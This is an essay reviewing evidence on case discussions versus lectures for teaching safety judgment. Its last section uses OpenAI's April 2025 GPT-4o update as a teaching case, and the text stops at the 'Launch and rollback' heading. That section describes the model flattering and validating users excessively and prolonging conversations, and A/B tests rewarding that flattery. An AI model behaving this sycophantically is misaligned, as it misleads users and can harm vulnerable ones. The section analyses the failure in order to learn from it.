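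The 2021 version of Cochrane's *Continuing education meetings and workshops* covers 215 trials and more than 28,000 health professionals. Compared with no teaching, meetings raised compliance with the desired practice by an average of 6.79 percentage points. Doctors who had been giving the recommended treatment to 50 of every 100 patients would now give it to about 57. The median gain was only 4 points, so a minority of very successful programmes probably pulled up the average. A quarter of the comparisons showed a gain of 0.29 points or less, and a quarter showed 13 or more. For patients' health, the average gain was 3.3 points and the median was 0.1.

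Very few of the 215 trials directly compared interactive meetings with lectures. Three trials with 370 professionals used yes-or-no measures of practice, and one with 192 professionals used a continuous measure. Cochrane gave this evidence its lowest certainty rating, "very low", and drew no conclusion about which format changes practice more.

The reviewers also ran a meta-regression, a method that treats each comparison as one data point and looks for features that go with larger effects. Lectures went with larger effects than interactive teaching, the reverse of the 2001 conclusion. This result is weak too, because nobody assigned the trials to a format at random, and teachers may well choose lectures for simple messages. Simple behaviours and shorter meetings also went with larger effects. Because the reviewers analysed one feature at a time, they could not tell whether lectures worked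 better or whether lecturers had easier tasks.

They also tested 22 features. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 68% chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% threshold. Poorly conducted trials reported larger effects, which could favour whichever format those trials happened to use. Some of the associations are also hard to believe as cause and effect, such as the apparently lower compliance in programmes that included skills training.

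The same caution applies to results that would favour a conference. In the meta-regression, larger effects were associated with goal-setting, feedback, comparison with colleagues and social support, all of which a well-run case review could offer. These are reasonable to try, but the association does not show that adding them to a meeting would improve it.

The 2001 conclusion is still repeated, although the evidence for it is out of date. *Evidence for continuing professional development standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a 2023 review, reports that lectures and similar teaching have very little impact on their own. It reproduces a count of earlier reviews in which 11 of 13 found a high or moderate effect of interactive teaching on clinicians' performance, while none found a high effect of lectures. The count comes from a 2005 overview by Bloom, which predates both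 Cochrane updates and, according to Forsetlund and colleagues, drew on 26 reviews from 1984 to 2004. Reviews from the same period also tend to include many of the same trials, so 11 favourable reviews are much weaker evidence than 11 independent findings would be.

### Medical ethics courses

Ethics teachers have mostly studied whether their courses work at all. In *Effectiveness of medical ethics education*, Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues (2021) reviewed 26 studies of courses for medical students, residents and senior doctors. They counted 19 studies with significant improvements, four with none and three with mixed results.

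The 19 successes are less impressive in detail. One of these studies found an improvement on only one of its six scales, and another described a dramatic improvement without giving any statistics. Only 5 of the 26 studies described randomisation, and 11 had a control group that did not receive the teaching. Most relied on questionnaires, and in two-thirds of those studies the researchers had written their own. People who have just taken an ethics course also know which answers the teacher hopes to see. Many participants were volunteers, who were probably more interested in ethics than their colleagues.

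Moreira and colleagues found no link between a course's format and its results, but they were unlikely to find one because 23 of the 26 studies used case discussion, alone or with lectures or role-play. Only one study tested lectures alone, and its results were mixed.

All four studies that found no significant effect used case discussion, two of them together with lectures. This is very weak evidence against case discussion, because few of the studies looked at courses without it. If the four results were spread at random across the 26 studies, all four would be from courses with case discussion about 59% of the time.

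The same four studies measured attitudes or behaviour, and two also measured knowledge. Forsetlund and colleagues describe a similar pattern in medical education generally, where teaching affects performance less than competence, and patients' health less still. But 18 of the 26 ethics studies measured attitudes or behaviour, so all four disappointing results would fall among them by chance about 20% of the time. The review also combines attitudes and behaviour in a single category, so it doesn't show how often behaviour itself changed.

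Little is known about how long the benefits last. Eight studies tested participants again months or years later. The improvement had lasted in four and disappeared in three, and the eighth had mixed results.

*Bioethical knowledge in students and health professionals*, a later review, concluded that programmes for practising professionals were equally effective, although their structures varied widely. The format of an ethics course may matter little. But the studies may also have used measures too crude to detect a difference, or researchers may seldom publish results from courses that failed.

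Comparisons are also difficult because the alternatives to case discussion often include cases. In a Munich pilot study, *Principle-based structured case discussions*, medical students in the comparison group gave short presentations on moral theories, but they also discussed more than five dilemma cases using those theories. The study could therefore compare two ways of discussing cases, but it couldn't compare case discussion with teaching that had none. The students' preferences also partly determined which course they took.

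Ethics cases also tend to come from the teacher, whereas a conference discusses the department's own patients. Kon (2006), in *Resident-generated versus instructor-generated cases in ethics and professionalism training*, tried both kinds in a course for pediatric residents at the University of California, Davis. The instructor's cases were landmark cases or came from his own experience, and the residents' cases were usually patients still on the ward. Of the 14 residents who returned the survey, four said they learned more from their own cases, three said they learned more from the instructor's, and seven saw no difference. Some residents said their own cases were easier to discuss and the lessons were immediately useful. Others found that the instructor's cases raised clearer issues.

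Fourteen opinions are too few to show which kind of case teaches more. Kon would have preferred to randomise residents to three versions of the course and test how they reasoned about ethical problems in their own patients' care, but considered this impractical. He also noted that no well-established way existed to test residents' conduct or the lasting effects of their training.

### Teaching residents about research misconduct

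A Chinese study by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of case-based learning and traditional lecture in teaching residents*, compares case discussion with a lecture more directly. The researchers taught residents about research misconduct, such as plagiarism and made-up data, using case discussion at one hospital and a lecture at another. The residents differed in seniority and education, so the researchers matched each resident at one hospital with a similar resident at the other. This left 298 people, 149 in each group.

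The same teacher taught both courses, which lasted about an hour and a half, using the same cases and slides. In the discussion course, small groups talked about each case for 15 minutes and then answered the teacher's questions. In the lecture course, the teacher presented the cases and called on residents to answer the same questions, which made it more interactive than many lectures. The study therefore compares discussing cases with hearing about them, not cases with abstract principles.

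Before and after the course, residents said in an online questionnaire whether they agreed with various forms of misconduct. The table shows how many of the 149 residents in each group agreed.

| Form of misconduct | Discussion, before | Discussion, after | Lecture, before | Lecture, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one form | 55 (36.9%) | 7 (4.7%) | 55 (36.9%) | 11 (7.4%) |
| Buying, selling or ghostwriting papers | 15 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
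| Plagiarism | 14 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Falsifying or fabricating results | 13 | 3 | 9 | 5 |

Acceptance fell steeply in both groups. The final counts were 7 people in one group and 11 in the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. A chi-squared test gives a value of about 0.95 and a p-value of about 0.33, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in three if the methods were equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points in favour of discussion to about 3 points in favour of the lecture. The researchers would have needed about 1,200 residents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

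Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that case discussion was more effective. They compared each group's answers before and after the course, but did not test the two groups' final answers against each other. Acceptance fell significantly for all seven forms of misconduct in the questionnaire in the discussion group, and for four in the lecture group. The other three were the most serious forms, and they suggest that lectures alone may not change attitudes to them.

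This reasoning is a common statistical mistake. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other do not show that the groups differ. Fewer people in the lecture group accepted the gravest forms at the start, so fewer could change their minds. The lecture group's fall from 9 to 5 was not significant, while the other group's fall from 13 to 3 was, but the groups ended only two people apart.

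Each method was also tested at only one hospital. Matching residents by seniority and education cannot remove differences between the hospitals, such as how seriously senior staff treat misconduct. The researchers did not follow up with the residents or measure their behaviour.

The most widely accepted form of misconduct was multiple submission, which means sending the same paper to more than one journal at once. Before the course, 47 residents in the discussion group and 49 in the lecture group saw nothing wrong with it. Many may not have known that journals forbid it. A lecture should correct that kind of ignorance about as well as a discussion, and the results are consistent with this. Median self-rated knowledge of research integrity also rose to 48 in both groups.

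### A randomised trial in Botswana

Barchi, Kasimatis-Singleton and colleagues (2013), in *Building research capacity in Botswana*, used random assignment, which avoids the problem of comparing one hospital with another. They enrolled 71 people, mostly university staff, researchers and current or future members of research ethics committees. Everyone was to attend two two-day seminars about three months apart and complete online modules in between. The researchers randomly chose 35 participants to also receive a case by e-mail every week for six weeks. These 35 wrote an analysis of each case, and the teachers replied with individual comments.

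Participants improved overall from 28.0 to 30.3 correct answers out of 40, but being assigned the cases made no detectable difference. It also did not help them recognise the ethical issues in five new cases. However, participants who completed all six cases answered 3.2 more questions correctly than the others, after adjustment for earlier scores, and the paper's conclusions emphasise this result.

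The advantage of those who finished may have little to do with the cases. People who complete six written assignments in their own time are probably more diligent or more interested than people who do not, and they may have studied the other material harder. Random assignment can remove such differences only if researchers compare everyone assigned to the cases with everyone who was not.

The two results are also hard to reconcile. Only 41 people returned for the final test, 22 of them from the case group, and 19 people in that group had finished all six cases. A three-question advantage among nearly all of its members should have raised the group's average, unless the group had started with lower scores. With 42% of participants missing, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit or produced a false one.

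Even a clear result would have had limited relevance to a conference. The cases were added to seminars that already included case work in small groups, so the trial tested the effect of extra cases rather than comparing cases with lectures. Participants also analysed the cases alone, by e-mail, without hearing what colleagues would have done. They found the cases the most interesting part of the course, but the teachers, who had to write at least 20 individual replies for each case, advised others to weigh the benefits carefully before committing so much time.

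### Pooled studies of ethics instruction

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are more favourable to cases. Barchi and colleagues cite one from 2009 that pooled 26 evaluations of ethics teaching for scientists and found a modest overall benefit. The more successful programmes were interactive and case-based, and gave participants practice in making realistic decisions. They also tended to be separate seminars rather than parts of existing courses.

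Discussion alone may not be what helped. When researchers later grouped ethics programmes by general approach, general discussion had an effect size of 0.31 and training in following norms 0.37, both considerably less effective than the better approaches. A group can discuss a case for an hour without anyone having to commit to a decision, which may be why programmes with practice did better.

Results from business are similar. *What is working, what is not, and what we need to know*, a meta-analysis of business school courses and workplace ethics training, found professional, focused, workshop-based programmes especially effective. Engineering teachers use cases widely, but *Engineering Students as Co-creators in an Ethics of Technology Course* notes a lack of rigorous research on whether cases work and on which approach suits which goal.

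These meta-analyses compare programmes from different studies, which is also the main weakness of Cochrane's meta-regression. A separate seminar on cases may attract keener students and better teachers than an hour of ethics inside another course. The tests may also favour case-based teaching, because students who practise on written cases and are then tested on written cases will improve partly through familiarity with the exercise.

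*Effective strategies for research integrity training* examined 75 effect sizes from 30 studies and concluded that researchers should analyse different learning outcomes separately. A lecture may be good enough for teaching rules while another method works better for teaching decisions, and a single average can hide that difference. Even a good score on a decision exercise is only evidence of learning (Kirkpatrick level 2), not of changed behaviour at work.

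Ethics teaching can also backfire. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers’ use of questionable research practices* reports results that did not support the main hypothesis, and the intervention seemed to encourage participants to rationalise their behaviour. The paper also cites research in which training in responsible conduct left trainees overconfident about handling problems. Such overconfidence would be particularly bad for safety judgment, which depends on people noticing when they might be wrong. The paper suggests that changing institutions may do more good than reforming individuals.

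### Choosing a format

A hospital can reasonably expect an educational meeting of any format to change practice a little. It is unclear from the trials whether case discussion changes behaviour more than a lecture does, because too few researchers have compared the two directly, and studies as small as the Chinese and Botswanan ones could miss a worthwhile difference.

The Cochrane trials also provide little evidence about the situations that conferences are supposed to help with. Most measured whether professionals followed a practice that experts had already recommended, such as offering a screening test. Few measured whether anyone recognised a hazard in time, which the on-call doctor failed to do. There are good arguments that working through a case would help more with this than a lecture would, but they aren't based on measurements.

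The choice therefore depends partly on how much work each format takes. If staff do not know a rule, a lecture is the sensible way to teach it, since it takes less preparation and can reach hundreds of people at once. If they know the rule but fail to notice when it applies, repeating it is unlikely to help much, and case discussion is worth trying even without proof that it works better. A department can also combine the two in one session by briefly explaining a principle and then working through a case that depends on it. Mixed formats had the largest median effect in the 2009 Cochrane review. That comparison is weak too, but adding ten minutes of explanation to a case discussion takes little extra work.

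## Experiments on learning from other people's errors

A doctor who knows that a fast pulse can mean hidden bleeding may still prescribe morphine over the telephone. The story of a colleague who made this mistake might help where the principle did not, for several possible reasons. An error with serious consequences may hold people's attention and show them how a reasonable decision goes wrong. People may also recognise a new situation by its resemblance to one they remember, and a principle on its own gives them little to compare it with. Explaining a decision aloud may expose gaps in their understanding. They may also find it easier to learn from somebody else's failure than from their own, because they have less reason to make excuses for it.

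Researchers have studied each of these explanations, mostly with firefighters, soldiers, students and surgeons. Few of the studies involved anything like a conference, so they test only parts of the argument for conferences.

### Stories with and without errors

Joung, Hesketh and Neal (2006), in *Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance*, tested whether people learn more from a story when it contains an error. The participants were 59 experienced firefighters training to take command at incidents. The researchers wrote stories based on real events. One group studied versions in which the commander made mistakes with severe consequences, and the other studied versions without mistakes. The training was meant to improve adaptive performance, the ability to cope with situations unlike those already practised.

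The results favoured the stories with errors, but the researchers claim only "some support" for the idea that people learn more from others' errors than from their successes. Researchers often use such wording when an advantage appears on some measures but not others. The study was also small, with about 30 people in each group. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect size was about 0.74 or more, which is large for a training method, so a moderate benefit could easily have produced mixed results.

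Unlike the other stories, the stories with errors contained both a mistake and a bad outcome, so it is unclear which of the two helped. This matters for near misses, which contain the mistake without the harm. If people learn from seeing the mistake, a near miss should teach almost as much as a disaster, and most organisations have many more near misses to discuss. But a near miss may have little effect if people learn because the consequences alarm them. The experiment also had no group that received only principles, so it cannot show that stories of any kind work better than teaching principles alone.

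Even if people learn more from errors than from successes, it may be a mistake for a review meeting to discuss only errors. In *After-Event Reviews*, Ellis and Davidi (2005) studied soldiers who reviewed their performance after each day of navigation exercises. Soldiers who discussed both their successes and their failures improved more than those who discussed only their failures. At the start, both groups understood their failures in more detail than their successes. A likely explanation is that people think hard about their failures without prompting, but accept a success without asking what caused it.

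The two studies are compatible, because Joung and colleagues compared errors with successes, Ellis and Davidi compared errors alone with a mixture, and a mixture could be better than either. However, the soldiers in Ellis and Davidi's study were reviewing their own exercises, and the study was a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. For a hospital, the findings suggest discussing the night a doctor went to the bedside and found the bleeding alongside the night nobody went. The surgeons in Leiden already do something close to this when they review every patient who went home that week.

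### Rules and remembered examples

A trainee who studies a dozen fires could infer a rule, such as "withdraw the crew when the fire reaches the roof". Or the trainee could remember the fires themselves and, at the next fire, do what worked at the most similar one. Psychologists call the second process exemplar learning. Both processes might lead to the same decision at most fires, so observers can't tell from a trainee's performance which one the trainee used.

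Neal, Godley and colleagues (2006), in *An examination of learning processes during critical incident training*, ran three experiments on this question. In the first two they used a technique called process dissociation, which separates two processes by comparing situations in which they agree with situations in which they conflict. An invented example shows the logic. Suppose that in some test fires both the rule and the most similar remembered fire favour withdrawal, and trainees withdraw 80% of the time. In other test fires the remembered fire favours withdrawal but the rule says to stay, and trainees withdraw 30% of the time. Let R be the probability that a trainee follows the rule, and E the probability that a trainee who does not follow it goes by resemblance:

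withdrawals when both favour it = R + (1 − R) × E = 0.8

withdrawals when only resemblance favours it = (1 − R) × E = 0.3

Subtracting the second line from the first gives R = 0.5, so E = 0.6. The trainees in this example would follow the rule 50% of the time and go by resemblance 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6). The calculation assumes that the two processes work independently, which may not be true when a person makes a real decision.

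Neal and colleagues found that their trainees used a mixture of rules and examples, and that different features of the training influenced the two processes. The result gives some support to the idea that cases add something to principles, because part of what the trainees learned was the examples themselves, but the examples did not replace the rule.

If people mainly learn rules, a few cases may be enough, provided that they look different on the surface but share the same lesson. A bleeding patient with a dry drain and an AI model with a clean test result could both illustrate one rule about missing evidence. If people mainly store examples, the number and range of cases matter much more. The cases should also resemble what the audience will face, so a spectacular failure that is unlikely to recur would be a poor choice. Remembered examples can also mislead people when a new situation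 looks like an old one but differs in an important detail. Since people seem to learn both ways, a sensible programme would use several varied cases for each important lesson and state the lesson explicitly.

In the third experiment, the researchers wanted trainees to use a rule flexibly, so they gave general instruction about the kinds of conditions in which it does not apply. They then tested the trainees on exceptions. Unexpectedly, the trainees fixated on the conditions that the instruction had mentioned and became worse at spotting others.

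Any meeting that ends with a list of lessons could run into this problem. A conference might conclude that a fast pulse is less worrying in a patient who has a fever or is anxious, and that a blood test is unreliable soon after bleeding starts. Staff could then check for only those exceptions and miss a blocked drain. Asking the group to think of other reasons the rule might fail could help, but Neal and colleagues' result does not show that it would.

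Research on live-fire drills also favours variety. According to Safety+Health's *Firefighters need more effective training*, trainees who went through one scenario several times said that they felt calmer and performed with less difficulty, but a new scenario brought their stress back to where it had been before the training. People who have rehearsed one emergency may therefore overestimate how ready they are for others. These were reports of stress during physical drills, so they are weak evidence of how well people apply lessons from a discussion.

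### Reviewing one's own performance

The strongest experimental evidence that discussing performance helps comes from studies of after-action reviews. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) pooled 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found an average effect size of 0.79 across several kinds of training outcome. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who took part in a review did better than about 79% of those who did not. Keiser and Arthur compare the 0.79 average with an earlier meta-analysis's estimate of 0.67 for task performance alone.

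These are very large effects for something that takes so little time. The average review in the earlier analysis lasted only 18 minutes. However, that analysis's estimate fell from 0.67 to 0.54 without the three most extreme results, and many of its studies did not assign people to reviews at random. The average effect was 1.07 in studies that used subjective ratings and 0.58 in those that used objective measures, perhaps because assessors who knew that a team had held a review expected it to do better.

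These figures are probably the most a conference could achieve, because an after-action review has several advantages. The participants remember what they did and why. They learn which of their own actions failed, and researchers usually measure them soon afterwards on a similar task. Someone at a conference hears about a colleague's patient and may not see a similar one for a year. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a summary for child welfare agencies, notes that most of the rigorous studies took place in training rather than at work. Of the 46 samples in the earlier meta-analysis, 40 came from simulated tasks. The six from real settings had an average effect of 0.56, which is still considerable, but those people were also reviewing their own work.

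An experiment with a computer game put some participants in a position closer to that of a conference audience. Ellis, Ganzach and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Filmed Versus Personal After-Event Reviews on Task Performance*, asked 112 students in Tel Aviv to run a simulated brewery for 15 minutes and win as much of the market as they could. The researchers then randomly assigned the students to three groups. One group spent ten minutes reviewing their own decisions with an experimenter, another watched a ten-minute film of the experimenter reviewing the game with somebody else, and the third took a break. Everyone then played again, starting in a different city.

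| Group | Market share, first game | Market share, second game | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed their own game | 2.16% | 5.79% | 3.63 |
| Watched another player's review | 2.12% | 4.98% | 2.86 |
| Took a break | 1.54% | 3.19% | 1.65 |

Together, the two groups with a review improved significantly more than the group that took a break instead. The gain from watching someone else's review did not differ significantly from the gain from having one's own, and Ellis and colleagues describe the two as quite similar. But when they compared each review group separately with the break group, only the personal review had a significant effect. On the raw figures, watching gave about 60% of the extra gain that a personal review gave. These results are consistent with watching being nearly as good as having a personal review, but also with watching having little effect.

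Even the students who watched the film had an advantage over a conference audience. They had played the same game minutes earlier and could compare the other player's reasoning with their own. The researchers had also picked the best film from a collection. A surgeon listening to a case about an operation they never perform would have much less to compare it with. The result suggests that a conference should let people commit to their own decision before they hear what the clinicians did, so they have something to compare it with.

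The benefit may also fade. In *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* (2022), Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues trained students in Chile on a computer simulation of escaping from a burning office building. After each practice session, a randomly chosen half answered questions about what they had intended, what had happened and what they would do next time, while the other half read unrelated literary passages. About 12 weeks later, 84 of the 96 students returned and tried to escape from a simulated hotel fire.

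The students who had held reviews lost slightly more of their skill over the 12 weeks and regained it slightly faster, but neither difference was significant. The study had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so a large lasting benefit is unlikely in this setting, though a small one is possible. Muñoz and colleagues also describe a randomised trial by Morgan and colleagues, in which anaesthetists' scores were 3.5% higher six to nine months after a single simulation with a review, while the control group's scores had not changed. Few other studies have looked beyond the end of training. This is a serious gap for rare failures, because people have to remember the lesson until they next need it.

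The meta-analyses also offer limited evidence about format. Keiser and Arthur found that reviews worked better when participants had an objective record of the event, such as a recording, instead of relying on memory. A conference could also show the original chart or test results in the order people saw them. More structure helped in military reviews but made little difference in health care. The evidence on facilitators is inconsistent. The earlier meta-analysis found much larger effects for reviews with a facilitator, but it had only two samples without one. Keiser and Arthur found that teams did best when they led their own reviews.

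### Surgeons' own failures and their colleagues'

Most people at a conference did not treat the patient, and a study of heart surgeons suggests that this may help them learn. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) analysed 6,516 operations by 71 surgeons in Massachusetts between 1999 and 2009. The surgeons were learning a new form of bypass surgery in which the heart keeps beating. The study counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards, which happened in about 3% of cases.

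For each operation, they counted the earlier deaths and survivals among the surgeon's own patients and among colleagues' patients at the same hospital, then estimated how these counts related to the odds that the next patient would die. Their model adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals, and general progress over the decade. The table converts their coefficients into percentage changes in the odds.

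| One additional earlier case | Change in the next patient's odds of dying | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Own patient died | 19% higher | p < 0.05 |
| Own patient survived | 0.7% lower | p < 0.05 |
| Colleague's patient died | 3.5% lower | p < 0.10 |
| Colleague's patient survived | 0.02% lower | Not significant |

For a patient with a 3% risk of dying, 19% higher odds raise that risk to about 3.5%. Surgeons had roughly 30 survivors for every death, so the small benefit of each success added up, and their results improved with experience overall.

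The researchers use attribution theory to explain the pattern. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances, such as an unusually sick patient, and other people's failures on what those people did. A surgeon who blames a death on bad luck has no reason to change anything, but may study the death of a colleague's patient for a mistake to avoid. Surgeons with more past successes seemed to cope better with failure. In one version of the model, an additional death stopped predicting worse results once a surgeon had about 276 successful operations. Most of the surgeons cannot have had nearly that many, since they averaged 92 operations in total.

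The finding about colleagues' failures is the more relevant half of the result to a conference, but also the weaker half. Its 95% confidence interval runs from odds about 7% lower to odds very slightly higher. The researchers did not know what the surgeons had heard about each other's patients, or whether they had discussed them at a meeting. A hospital might also respond to a series of deaths by changing its equipment or sending risky patients elsewhere, which would improve every surgeon's results even if none had learned anything.

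The apparent harm from a surgeon's own failures has other possible explanations. A surgeon whose skill was declining, or who had started taking patients with risks the records did not capture, would have more past and future deaths. KC and colleagues found no significant link between a surgeon's past failures and patients' measured risk before surgery, but they acknowledge that unmeasured changes over time could still matter.

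Deaths at other hospitals had no significant effect. The researchers included them to rule out changes across the whole field, but the result also bears on whether surgeons learn from failures at other hospitals. They may seldom have heard the details of those deaths. If AI developers are similar, they may learn little from news that another company's model has failed unless someone reconstructs the case for them.

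Another reason for caution is that Gino later faced allegations, which Gino denies, of falsifying data in other papers. Gino's co-authors responded by setting up Many Co-Authors, a website that collects information about where the data in their joint papers came from, but nobody has vetted that information. Evidence from independent researchers is therefore especially valuable.

A later study of surgeons agrees only in part. Davis, in *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning*, summarises work by Sunkee Lee and Jisoo Park on more than 300 heart surgeons in California between 2003 and 2018. The surgeons' performance at first improved as their own failures accumulated, then declined. The decline came later among surgeons with elite training or certified expertise. Lee and Park suggest that each failure offers something to learn but also reduces the motivation to learn, and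 that the discouragement eventually outweighs what there is to learn. On this account, people can learn from their own failures, at least the early ones.

Laboratory experiments avoid many of the problems with the surgical data. In *Not Learning From Failure—the Greatest Failure of All*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019) report five experiments with a total of 1,674 people. Participants answered questions with two possible answers and then learned whether they had been right or wrong, so either message revealed the correct answer. On a later test, they remembered less after hearing that they had been wrong than after hearing that they had been right, even when the researchers paid them for learning. When participants saw another person's results instead, they learned as much from the other person's failures as from that person's successes.

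The two sets of results largely agree: people learned less from their own failures than from their own successes, but this disadvantage disappeared when the failure was somebody else's. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach suggest that failure threatens people's self-esteem, so they stop paying attention. KC and colleagues propose a similar explanation, although a surgeon who blames bad luck may be paying close attention and reaching the wrong conclusion. The surgical data and, to some extent, the firefighter data support the stronger claim that others' failures teach more than others' successes, but the experiments do not.

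The pattern may also depend on how common success is. *When Success Is Rare and Competitive*, a study of Formula One racing, gives the opposite combination in its subtitle, learning from "others' success and my failure". The rarer outcome is more informative, which means failure in surgery, where most operations succeed, and victory in Formula One, where most entrants lose. AI model launches are closer to surgery in this respect if most cause no serious harm.

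After-action reviews have large benefits even though participants discuss their own mistakes. Unlike a surgeon alone with a bad result, participants have somebody who asks them to explain each decision, usually face low stakes, and get another attempt. The brewery experiment suggests that self-esteem matters even with this help. The personal review mainly helped students who had been confident beforehand, while confidence made no detectable difference for those who watched the film. At a conference, the audience may therefore learn more than the doctor whose case is discussed, particularly if that doctor is junior and already shaken.

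### Software and AI developers

Research on developers has mostly tested principles and asked people about cases, without comparing the two. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that required an ethical decision, and explicitly told some participants to consider the code. The instruction had no observed effect on decisions compared with a control group.

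The result supports the view that a written principle does little by itself, even when people have it in front of them. But it does not show that studying a case would do more, because no group studied one. The participants also responded to written scenarios, where the ethical problem is easier to notice than it would be at work. A code might make little difference in such scenarios because most people can already see the problem, and a case discussion could fail for the same reason.

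*The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness of AI Harms* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) describes a class activity that did use real failures. Students on a university course about the social and ethical side of AI explored the database, a public collection of reports about harm, or near harm, from AI systems. Afterwards they had a better sense of how common and serious such harms are, and felt more urgency about building safe systems and holding people accountable. These findings come largely from the students' own accounts, so they concern reaction and perhaps learning (Kirkpatrick levels 1 and 2). The students had also enrolled on a course about ethics, and any good teaching might have made them more concerned.

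Safety judgment requires more than knowing that a system caused harm. A student can learn that recruitment software has discriminated against women without learning what its developers saw in their test results, or when they could have stopped. Public collections of cases are seldom designed to teach that. In the scoping review *Learning about AI ethics from cases*, Knight and colleagues identified 14 collections and examined what each one records. Most recorded the harm, and few referred explicitly to ethical concepts. For a case review, the more important omission would be the sequence of decisions inside the company. Outsiders rarely know this sequence, so a teacher who relies on a public database can usually describe the outcome but cannot pause the case for discussion at the point where someone had to decide.

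More recent research suggests that developers may already know enough about AI failures. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people who build products on AI models that others have trained. They interviewed 16 developers, surveyed 86 and compared the developers' concerns with 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The developers generally knew a good deal about how AI can fail, but their precautions were often inadequate, especially early in a project, when they were preparing the work and choosing a model.

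Like the on-call doctor, who had also learned about bleeding, these developers showed a gap between knowing and acting, which could be an argument for practising decisions on real cases. Gao and colleagues instead attribute the gap to a lack of concrete guidelines, company policies and good documentation for the models the developers used. They recommend a checklist of precautions that experts keep up to date. A developer who cannot find out how a supplier tested its model will not learn this from a case discussion. Developers at the companies that train the models have more of this information, and their harder problem may be deciding what an ambiguous result means.

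## OpenAI's sycophantic model update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The test results were good, but some experienced testers were uneasy. OpenAI later published much of the evidence it had at the time, so outsiders can discuss the decision roughly as a medical conference would discuss a patient. However, the outcome is famous, so it takes some effort to consider the decision without hindsight.

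Most of the facts come from two accounts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is the company's own explanation, published a week after the launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous.

### Before the launch

OpenAI makes an update by testing many small changes to training separately and then combining them in one model. The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seemed a sensible guide because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

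Engineers produced many candidate models and kept the few that scored highest on evaluations of intelligence and safety. They then compared these in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The offline evaluations, which involve no live users, also generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour.

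No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested the model's answers to questions on subjects such as suicide. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the launch process did not yet include this work.

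The remaining evidence came from people who had talked to the model. According to OpenAI, some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. They imply that this happened before the launch but give no date.

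Anyone preparing the case for a meeting would need to settle this disagreement first, because ignoring a vague feeling is a different mistake from ignoring a named fault. It would also help to know whether the people deciding on the launch had heard about the odd e-mails that users sent to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in March. The users described incredible conversations in which they said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

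A chair would stop the story here and ask everyone to write down what they would do.

### The options

OpenAI had at least four options, but it describes only two, which were to launch the update or to withhold it "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". This framing makes launching sound like the reasonable choice.

The first option was to launch the update. The model did well on several kinds of measurement, and the users who tried it liked it. Testers who know the old version well may dislike any change of tone, and a company that lets unexplained unease block a release may never release anything. OpenAI could also restore the old version quickly if something went wrong.

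OpenAI could instead have held the update back. The testers were experienced model designers, and OpenAI employed them to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. The good results were also weak evidence against their concerns, because people tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model could win an A/B test as easily as an excellent one.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes this argument more precise:

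odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the model is sycophantic / chance of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose that before any testing the probability of serious sycophancy was 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If sycophantic and sound models were equally likely to do well in the A/B test, a good result would leave those odds unchanged. If testers felt uneasy about 60% of sycophantic models and 20% of sound ones, their unease would be three times as likely with a sycophantic model, and would raise the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. But if they felt uneasy about 50% of sound models, the probability would rise only to about 12%.

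These numbers are invented. OpenAI has not published the real ones, including how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier models that turned out well. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can judge how strong the warning was.

A third option was to wait a few days and build a test based on the warning. Staff could have asked the testers which conversations had bothered them, written similar prompts about bad business plans or stopping medication, and compared HH with the model already in use. They could have used existing examples, including a sycophancy evaluation that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed in 2022 and two public sets of test questions listed by Georgetown Law. A hurried test could still have missed the problem, since a model might stick to the facts when a user disagrees but encourage the user's anger.

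Finally, OpenAI could have released the update only to volunteers and watched how they used it over several weeks. This would have shown more about long-term effects than a short A/B test, but it would have exposed some people to a model that the testers distrusted.

In hindsight, the quick test looks like the best choice because it required little effort and could have swayed the decision either way. A group that does not know the outcome might reasonably disagree.

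### Launch and rollback

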